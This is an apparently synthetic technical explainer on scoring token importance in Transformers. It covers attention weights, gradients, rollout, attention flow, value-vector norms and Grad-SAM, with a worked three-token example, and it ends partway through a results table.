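# Scoring token importance in Transformers by combining gradients, features and attention

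## What is a token attribution, and which parts of a Transformer does it use?

A token attribution is a list of scores for how much each token in a model's input affected one output. A token is a unit of input, such as a word piece or an image patch. If a model labels a film review as positive, "good" might get a high score, "dull" a negative one and "the" a score near zero. People who build or audit models use these scores to check whether a prediction is based on sensible evidence or on an accident of the training data.

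*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced Transformers, a family of neural networks, for machine translation. Attribution methods use three kinds of quantity from inside these networks. An attention weight is the share that one token's information has in another token's update. Features are the vectors that represent each token at each layer. Gradients measure how the output would change if a feature or a weight changed slightly.

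### What a score can state

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines attribution as the task of computing a vector $R^c = (R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N)$ that holds the contribution of each of the N input features to $S_c$, the value of one chosen network output c. For a classifier, the chosen output is usually a logit, the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. For a text generator, it is typically the logit of one candidate next token.

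The "contribution" in that definition depends on which reference input represents "without this input". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The paper applies integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along the path from a reference input to the real one. With (0, 0) as the reference, each input receives one half. With (1, 0) as the reference, $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 1, since only $x_2$ has changed. Both answers are valid for their reference, and both are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output between the reference and the real input. Many attribution papers choose a reference without stating it.

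*AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) separates the size of a token's effect from its direction. The absolute value of a signed score ranks the tokens by influence, and the sign shows whether a token supported the output or worked against it. Some methods, such as reading raw attention weights, return only nonnegative scores. In the film review, such a method could rank "dull" as influential but could not show that it lowered the output score.

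Scores also differ in whether they depend on the output being explained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation, an older technique that alters the gradient as it passes back through the network, produces nearly the same heatmap for "cat" as for "dog". Grad-CAM highlights the cat for one class and the dog for the other, which makes it class-specific. Attention weights are class-independent because the model computes them before anyone chooses a class to examine, so a user who asks about "positive" and then about "negative" gets the same scores both times.

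### One block, step by step

A Transformer first turns each token into a vector. A text model looks the token up in a learned table, which for Llama 3 70B has about 128,000 entries of 8,192 numbers each (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). The Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and passes each patch through a learned linear map (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens.

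The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that have the same layout but different learned weights. Each block takes one feature vector $h_i$ per token and outputs a new one. The description below covers layer normalization last because its position varies between models.

The block begins by multiplying every feature vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for each token:

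$$q_i = h_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = h_i W^K, \qquad v_i = h_i W^V$$

Serret compares the arrangement to a database. A database returns the value whose key equals the query, whereas attention returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well each key matches. The match between token i's query and token j's key is their dot product. A softmax turns the matches into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 for each i:

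$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small.

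Token i's update is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

One such computation is an attention head. A block runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$:

$$a_i = \left(o_i^{1}, \dots, o_i^{H}\right) W^O$$

The original Transformer used 8 heads of 64 dimensions each for features of length 512. The base versions of ViT and of the text model BERT both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single input produces 144 attention matrices. Any method that computes one score per token from attention needs a rule for combining them.

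Next comes the skip connection, which adds the block's input to the attention output:

$$u_i = h_i + a_i$$

Token i therefore keeps its own features whatever the attention weights are, even if its attention weight to itself is zero.

The last component is a feed-forward network, with a skip connection of its own:

$$\text{FFN}(u_i) = \max(0,\, u_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. The network is also nonlinear. Its nonlinearity was originally a max, which later models, including ViT, replace with smoother functions.

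Papers on attribution often simplify the Transformer block. Qiang and colleagues write it as $h_i^{l} = W^O\left(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} V(h_j^{l-1}) + h_i^{l-1}\right)$, which omits normalization and the feed-forward network and puts the skip term inside the output matrix, whereas BERT and ViT add it after applying $W^O$. The formula is adequate as a sketch, but it doesn't show exactly how much the skip path carries.

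Token j affects token i's update in two ways. Its value enters the weighted sum, and its key helps set the attention weights, including those that other tokens receive. Methods that hold the attention weights fixed account only for the effect through the value.

### Where the normalization sits

Layer normalization keeps the features at a steady scale. For a vector u whose d components have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

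$$\text{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. Many recent models use a cheaper variant, RMS normalization, which only divides by the root mean square.

The original Transformer normalizes after each addition. So does BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a model for tasks such as classifying sentences and answering questions. ViT, GPT-2 and most text generators after GPT-2 normalize the input of each attention or feed-forward step and leave the skip path unchanged. In the table, x is the input of such a step and f is the step itself.

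| Placement | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| After the addition (post-norm) | LN(x + f(x)) | original Transformer, BERT |
| Before the step (pre-norm) | x + f(LN(x)) | ViT, GPT-2, Llama 3 |
| On both sides of the step (Peri-LN) | x + LN(f(LN(x))) | Gemma 3 |

Models switched from post-norm to pre-norm because pre-norm is easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that post-norm models have large expected gradients near the output layer at initialization. In their German-to-English translation test, a post-norm model scored only 8.45 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) when training began at the full learning rate, compared with about 34 when the rate rose gradually. Pre-norm models did not need the gradual increase. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard, and *Peri-LN*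 (2025) describes a more recent variant that normalizes before and after each sublayer.

For attribution the placement matters because it changes what the skip connection carries. In a pre-norm model with L blocks, the final features of a token are a plain sum:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)} \right)$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ and $f_i^{(l)}$ are what attention and the feed-forward network added in block l. This sum goes through only one more normalization before the prediction. In BERT, a normalization follows every addition and rescales both the token's old features and the newly added ones by a σ that depends on both. A rule that treats the skip path as an untouched copy therefore fits ViT better than BERT. However, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that features in pre-norm models can grow exponentially over the layers,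 so raw feature sizes from an early and a late layer are hard to compare.

### The [CLS] token

A classifier needs one vector for the whole input, but a block outputs one vector per token. BERT therefore adds an extra token, [CLS], to the front of every input and passes its final feature vector C to the classifier. In the simplest case, the classifier is a single learned matrix W that produces the logits $C W^T$. ViT does the same for images, with a learned vector placed before the patches. Through training, [CLS] comes to hold the information from other tokens that the classification requires. Devlin and colleagues warn that C is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned for a task.

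A BERT or ViT classifier bases its prediction on [CLS] alone at the last layer, so the natural attention weights to read are those in the row from [CLS] to the other tokens. But [CLS] is also an input token and usually receives a score of its own. As *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points out, [CLS] corresponds to no word and its position carries no meaning, so a user learns little about the text from a high [CLS] score.

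GPT-type models do not use such a token and instead predict the next token from the features at the last position. A mask sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero, whereas in BERT every token can attend to tokens on both its left and right.

### A worked example: "good" and "dull"

A very small model is enough to show how the methods differ. It has one layer and one head, with no normalization and no feed-forward network. Each token's feature is a single number, which also serves as its value. The input is [CLS] followed by the words "good" and "dull":

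| Token | Feature and value | Attention weight from [CLS] | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dull | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The score for the positive class is the new feature of [CLS], which is its old feature, carried by the skip connection, plus the weighted sum:

$$y = 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 - 0.6 = 1.1$$

We treat the attention weights as constants here and in later uses of this example, unless stated otherwise. This removes the path through the keys and makes y a linear function of the three features, so readers can check each method's arithmetic by hand.

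### Gradient, gradient times input and Grad-CAM

The gradient of y with respect to a token's features is the list of partial derivatives $\partial y / \partial h_i$. It gives the rate at which y changes when the features change slightly. A saliency map, the earliest attribution of this kind, uses the derivative or its absolute value. In the example, the derivatives are 1.2 for [CLS], 0.5 for "good" and 0.3 for "dull". The [CLS] derivative is the sum of 1 from the skip connection and 0.2 from attention.

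The derivative for "dull" is positive even though the word lowers the score, because a gradient measures how sensitive y is to a change in the feature, not what the token contributes at its present value. Raising the feature of "dull" from −2 to −1.9 would raise y by 0.03.

Gradient times input supplies the missing factor. For features with several components, it multiplies each component by its own derivative and adds the products:

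$$R_i = \sum_k h_{i,k}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order Taylor approximation. Near the actual features, y is roughly linear, and extending this linear approximation to $h_i = 0$ estimates how much y would fall if the token's features were zero. The implied reference is therefore the zero vector, which does not correspond to any word in a text model.

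In the example, the scores are 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 for [CLS], 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "good" and 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 for "dull". They have the expected signs, and they sum to exactly y = 1.1 because the example is linear. Sarpong and Commey state that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions, but it is also complete for piecewise linear networks, such as plain ReLU networks, if they have no bias terms. A real Transformer is neither linear nor piecewise linear, because it uses softmax and normalization, so the sum of its scores may be far from the output.

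Grad-CAM comes from image recognition with convolutional networks, an older type of model whose layers put out a stack of feature maps. Each map $A^k$ is a grid that records how strongly the network detected pattern k at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of a map and average it over the Z cells, which gives one weight per map:

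$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

They then add up the maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The α here is an averaged gradient and is unrelated to attention. Grad-CAM discards negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes, and the paper reports that without this step the maps sometimes cover more than the desired object. When boxes drawn from the maps were used to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for plain gradients.

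The formula carries over to a Transformer if tokens replace grid cells and feature components replace maps. The example has a single component, so its weight is the average of the three derivatives, (1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The scores become 0.67 for [CLS], 0.67 for "good" and 0 for "dull". Averaging removes the difference between [CLS] and "good", and the final step hides the one word that opposed the prediction. These losses matter little when outlining a cat in an image, but they matter for text, where a single word can reverse the prediction. The Transformer methods that borrow from Grad-CAM change either the averaging or the final step.

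### Deletion tests

Gradient times input and Grad-CAM have given different scores for the same three tokens, and there are no true scores to check them against. The usual substitute is a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of their scores and tracks how the model's output changes. If the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes, removing the highest-scored tokens first should quickly make the prediction worse.

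Qiang and colleagues summarize the damage in two ways. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class ŷ after deletion of the top k% of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{k}) \right]$$

N is the number of test examples and $\tilde{x}_i^{k}$ is example i without those tokens. A higher AOPC is better. To avoid an arbitrary k, they delete 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the tokens and average the results. The log-odds score compares logarithms and replaces the tokens with padding, so that the length of the input stays the same:

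$$\text{LOdds}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{k})}{p(\hat{y} \mid x_i)}$$

A lower score is better. Despite the score's name, its formula uses a ratio of probabilities rather than odds. The two scores can even differ in direction. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Qiang and colleagues tested attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers. Deleting its top-scored tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.151 on average, but masking them raised the average log-probability by 0.321.

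Other papers plot the model's output against the fraction of tokens removed and report the area under the curve (AUC). A small area is good when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, because the output should fall early, but a large area is good when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, because the output should change little until late. Sarpong and Commey also describe insertion, which starts from an empty or blurred input and adds tokens starting with the highest-scored, and the paired scores of comprehensiveness (the drop in the model's output when the top tokens are removed) and sufficiency (the drop when only the top tokens are kept).

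In the example, suppose that the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns y into the probability of the positive class, and that removing a word sets its value to zero:

| Words removed | y | Probability | Fall in probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.105 | −0.150 |
| dull | 1.7 | 0.846 | −0.095 | 0.120 |
| both | 1.2 | 0.769 | −0.018 | 0.024 |

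Gradient times input ranks "good" above "dull". Removing the words in that order lowers the probability from 0.750 to 0.646, then raises it to 0.769, and the area under the curve is 0.70. In the reverse order, the probability first rises to 0.846 and the area is 0.80, so the ranking passes the test in both directions.

However, the result depends on how a token is removed. If "dull" is deleted from the sequence and the other match scores stay the same, the softmax spreads its weight over the remaining tokens. [CLS] then receives 2/7 and "good" 5/7, and y rises to 2.0 instead of 1.7. If "good" is deleted instead, y drops to 0.2 rather than 0.6. This makes "good" worth 0.9 rather than 0.5, because deleting it also increases the weight on "dull". In a real model, a text with missing words may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the drop reflects the damage to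 the text rather than the importance of the missing word.

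## Why are attention weights alone not enough?

A model with attention computes its attention weights on every run, so using them as importance scores requires no extra computation. Many papers on language models presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for a prediction. Three studies examined this practice in 2019, using models simpler than Transformers, mostly text classifiers. In these classifiers, an encoder turns each word into a vector, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction from that average. The encoder was usually a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, so each vector can also hold information from the surrounding words.

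### The case against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected attention weights that explain a prediction to agree with other measures of a word's importance. They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changed when the word was left out. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Attention and gradients had a mean τ of about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the figures rose to 0.69 and about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement. Its vector for a word such as "waste" may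 hold information from the whole review, so a high weight on that vector is not necessarily a high weight on the word.

To test the other expectation, they kept the trained model fixed and searched, one text at a time, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the same. They found very different substitutes for many texts. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shifting weight away from a few informative words in these records did change the output, probably because the prediction depends on those words.

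Attention's low agreement with gradients is weak evidence against it by itself, because gradients are not ground truth either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But Jain and Wallace also found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average.

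In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the output layer. In models whose final attention layer covers sentences, the decision for 84% to 90% of test documents stayed the same whether they removed the top-weighted sentence or a random one.

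They then removed vectors in order until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering by the gradient with respect to each attention weight worked better. In 10 of 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often worked slightly better than the gradient alone. In models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

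### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and chose weights separately for each text, so they did not show that a single model could produce them all. An average IMDb film review has 179 tokens and the classifier has only one output, so many weightings can be expected to give the same result. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

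Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One made all attention weights equal. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false positives) only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model barely needs attention for that task, so changing the weights without changing its predictions proves little. On the diabetes records, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between these models, so substituting very different weights is less impressive for that group.

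To test whether attention weights are meaningful outside the model that learned them, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from a trained recurrent model. So the recurrent model's weights carry information about which words are useful.

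In the last test, a stricter version of the search for substitutes, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb it reached an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original, with a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 between the two sets of weights (the maximum is about 0.69). The text-by-text search had exaggerated how much the weights can vary, but the basic finding held up. However, the simple network scored only 0.700 when it used the second model's weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the finding may be limited to classification.

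The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, and they defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. They too warn against treating the weights as the only true explanation of a prediction. Token attributions are supposed to be faithful, so attention weights can serve as a clue but need to be checked.

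These studies largely used classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, and their models had only one or two attention layers. BERT has 12, and each one mixes the tokens further. By the last layer, the features at the position of "good" can hold information from every other word. In a Transformer, attention itself causes the mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in recurrent encoders.

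### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input tokens. They start from a simplified block in which a token's value is just its current features, with no learned matrices, normalization or feed-forward network. Let $V_l$ be the matrix that holds one row of features per token at layer l, and $A_l$ the attention matrix of that layer, averaged over its heads. The skip connection adds the old features to the attention output:

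$$V_{l+1} = V_l + A_l V_l = (A_l + I)\, V_l$$

Here I is the identity matrix. Each row of $A_l$ sums to 1, so each row of $A_l + I$ sums to 2, and dividing by 2 turns the entries back into shares:

$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\, A_l + 0.5\, I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across all L layers:

$$R = \hat{A}_L\, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

For a BERT-type classifier, the token scores are the [CLS] row of R. The one-half comes from this algebra, not from a measurement. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that a fixed half fits the measured influence of tokens poorly.

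In the example with "good" and "dull", [CLS] has attention weights of 0.2 on itself, 0.5 on "good" and 0.3 on "dull". Rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 to [CLS]'s weight on itself for the skip connection, which gives scores of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

With more layers, the matrix product adds up all the paths from an input token to the output. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes this out for three tokens and two layers. The share of the first token's input in its own final features is

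$$\hat{A}^2_{1,1}\hat{A}^1_{1,1} + \hat{A}^2_{1,2}\hat{A}^1_{2,1} + \hat{A}^2_{1,3}\hat{A}^1_{3,1}$$

where the superscripts number the layers. Each term is one path, through a different token in the middle.

Suppose the example has a second layer with the same attention weights as the first, and "good" and "dull" each give 0.2 to [CLS], 0.2 to themselves and 0.6 to each other. After mixing with the identity matrix, the weights on [CLS], "good" and "dull" are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the row for "good", and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the row for "dull". The rollout score of "good" is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.345. "Dull" gets 0.255 and [CLS] gets 0.4. Both words now score higher relative to [CLS] because their information can also reach it through the other word.

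### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same mixed matrices but treats each entry as a capacity, the most that a link can carry, instead of a proportion. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the output position without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest capacity allows, so the minimum of its entries replaces their product. Paths that share a link also share its capacity, so adding up all paths would count that capacity more than once. The method therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

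With two layers, no paths to the same token share a link, so we can do the sum by hand. "Good" gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.65 and "dull" gets 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.55. The scores no longer sum to 1 because we solve a separate flow problem for each token. They are also closer together, since "good" scores 18% higher than "dull", compared with 35% higher under rollout. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in their model, where flow spread its scores over a group of tokens and rollout was more focused.

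For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ and that of flow as $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$. A ViT with 12 layers and 197 tokens (196 patches plus [CLS]) would need roughly 500,000 steps for rollout and 200 billion for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

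### How well rollout and flow did

Abnar and Zuidema trained a Transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. For each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation of the attention-based scores with these changes, and separately with input gradients.

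They repeated the comparison with gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they used to classify the sentiment of 100 film-review sentences. The table gives the mean correlations.

| Scores | Token replacement, layer 1 | Token replacement, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 | Gradients, DistilBERT, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
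| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention in the small model. But raw attention from the first layer, where the weights still refer to individual tokens, did almost as well as either, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation for raw attention drops to 0.10 at layer 2 and below zero at layers 3 and 4. This suggests that rollout corrects for the mixing of information between tokens but doesn't improve much on the best raw attention weights.

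The DistilBERT result is more discouraging. All three correlations are close to zero, with standard deviations of about 0.2 across sentences, and a lead of 0.05 over 100 sentences is hard to tell from noise. In the small model's task, one noun usually decides the answer, whereas sentiment can depend on several conflicting words. This may explain part of the gap, although Abnar and Zuidema did not test it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* also notes that the pair compared their methods only with raw attention and did not use a benchmark whose importance labels are independent of the model.

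Abnar and Zuidema caution that these results come from models without causal masking, under which both methods would favor early tokens.

### What rollout leaves out

The one-layer example meets every assumption of rollout, so multiplying the rollout scores by the features, adding the products and doubling the sum gives the exact output: 2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × (−2)) = 1.1. Rollout by itself stops before multiplying by the features, so its scores don't account for the size of the features, the sign of their effect or the output being explained.

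"Dull" has a larger feature than "good", and setting that feature to zero changes the output more (by 0.6, compared with 0.5 for "good"). Yet raw attention and rollout both wrongly rank "good" first, with rollout scoring it 0.25 and "dull" 0.15.

Rollout scores, like raw attention weights, are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token counts for or against a prediction. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's own tests, the sentence begins "the article on" and also contains the plural "systems". Both rollout and flow gave high scores to "article" and "systems", although "article" calls for a singular verb and "systems" is a distraction.

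Finally, rollout scores, like the attention weights they are computed from, do not depend on the class being explained. If the example had a negative class with logit −y, "dull" would support that class most strongly, contributing +0.6, but the word's rollout score would still be 0.15.

### Measuring the weighted value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, addressed the size of the features. They rewrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one vector per token:

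$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h) = (h W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

The function f combines the value and output matrices, and $b^V$ is a bias that some models add to the value. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring token j's contribution by the length of its vector in the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(h_j) \rVert$. A token with a large attention weight adds almost nothing if $f(h_j)$ is very short. For several heads, they add a token's vectors across heads before taking the length, so that opposite contributions cancel.

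Earlier work had found that BERT gives remarkably large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. The proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues explains this mismatch. In 992 Wikipedia sequences, they found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector f(h). The vector tends to be shorter when the weight is larger, which keeps the separator's contribution small. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, a pattern that the attention weights do not show.

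They also tested the measure against human judgments, using a Transformer that translates German into English. People had marked which German word corresponds to which English word, and the task was to recover these pairs from the attention between the two sentences. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. The error rate of fast_align, a dedicated alignment program, was 28.4%. This is good evidence that vector length adds information, but recovering word pairs is a different task from explaining a prediction.

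In the worked example, each vector has a single component, so its length is the absolute value of weight times value:

| Token | Gradient times input | Attention weight | Rollout | Length of weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| dull | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The new measure correctly ranks "dull" above "good". It gives [CLS] only 0.2 because it covers the attention output but not the skip connection. The measure is a length, so it is never negative and still doesn't indicate whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

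Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, recover a sign by also using the direction of each vector. They multiply the attention weight by the vector's length relative to the whole attention output $a_i$, and by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(h_j) \rVert}{\lVert a_i \rVert}\, \cos\left(a_i, f(h_j)\right)$$

The scores sum to 1, and a token gets a negative score if its vector points against the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the absolute values of these scores on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Raw attention was the least reliable guide to which tokens mattered, attention multiplied by vector length was better, and the scores that account for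 direction were best. The tests excluded tokens that receive heavy attention but carry little meaning, whose removal would have hurt the attention-based rankings disproportionately.

However, the sign of a score is relative to the output of the attention layer, not to a class. In the worked example, the attention output is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the scores are 2 for [CLS], 5 for "good" and −6 for "dull". If the feature of "dull" were −3 instead of −2, the attention output would be −0.2 and the scores would become −1, −2.5 and 4.5. "Dull" would then have a positive score, although it would lower the logit of the positive class even more than before.

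## How do gradients make attention maps specific to one output?

Attention weights and rollout scores are the same for every class. A gradient is computed backward from one chosen logit, so it can differ between classes. Several methods therefore multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight. They differ mainly in how they combine these products across heads and layers and how they handle negative values.

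### The gradient of an attention weight

The output of one head for token i is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. If $\alpha_{ij}$ rises slightly and everything else stays fixed, $o_i$ moves in the direction of $v_j$. The chain rule then gives the effect on the logit y:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) derives the same identity for whole matrices. The derivative is positive if token j's value vector points in a direction that raises the logit, and negative if it points the other way. One backward pass yields the derivatives for every attention weight in every layer. These derivatives also reflect the later feed-forward networks and the classifier, which rollout ignores.

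Multiplying the derivative by the weight gives an estimate of what the connection contributes:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot \left(\alpha_{ij} v_j\right)$$

The score $c_{ij}$ is gradient times input, with the attention weight as the input. To first order, it equals how much y would fall if $\alpha_{ij}$ were zero and the other weights stayed the same. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the weighted value vector, whereas $c_{ij}$ measures how far that vector moves the head's output in the direction that raises the logit. $c_{ij}$ can therefore be positive or negative, and it depends on the class.

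In the one-layer example with "good" and "dull", the derivatives equal the token values 1, 1 and −2. The products are 0.2 for [CLS], 0.5 for "good" and −0.6 for "dull". They add up to 0.1, which is attention's whole contribution to y = 1.1. The remaining 1 comes through the skip connection, which the products don't include. For a negative class with logit −y, all three products change sign.

The estimate treats the weights as independent, but the softmax forces them to sum to 1, so one weight can rise only if others fall. The derivative with respect to the match score before the softmax accounts for this and equals $\alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot (v_j - o_i)$. In the example, this gives 0.18, 0.45 and −0.63. The order is the same here, but a token whose value $v_j$ equals the weighted average $o_i$ would score zero, however large its $c_{ij}$.

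### Grad-SAM

BERT has 144 attention matrices and so 144 maps of products for each input. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, average them. With L layers, H heads and N tokens, the score of token j is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}^{l,h} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{l,h}}\right)^{+}$$

where the superscript + means that negative values become zero. A token scores high if other tokens attend to it strongly and if still more attention to it would raise the logit. Barkan and colleagues discard negative gradients because they found many attention weights in BERT that were close to zero but had negative gradients. Added together, these small negative products could cancel the few positive ones that carried the information.

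They tested this by keeping only the top-scored 20% or 30% of a text's tokens, masking the rest and measuring the F1 score of the classifier:

| Score of a connection | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Gradient, positive part | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention times gradient, signed | 0.778 | 0.743 |
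| Grad-SAM | 0.921 | 0.949 |
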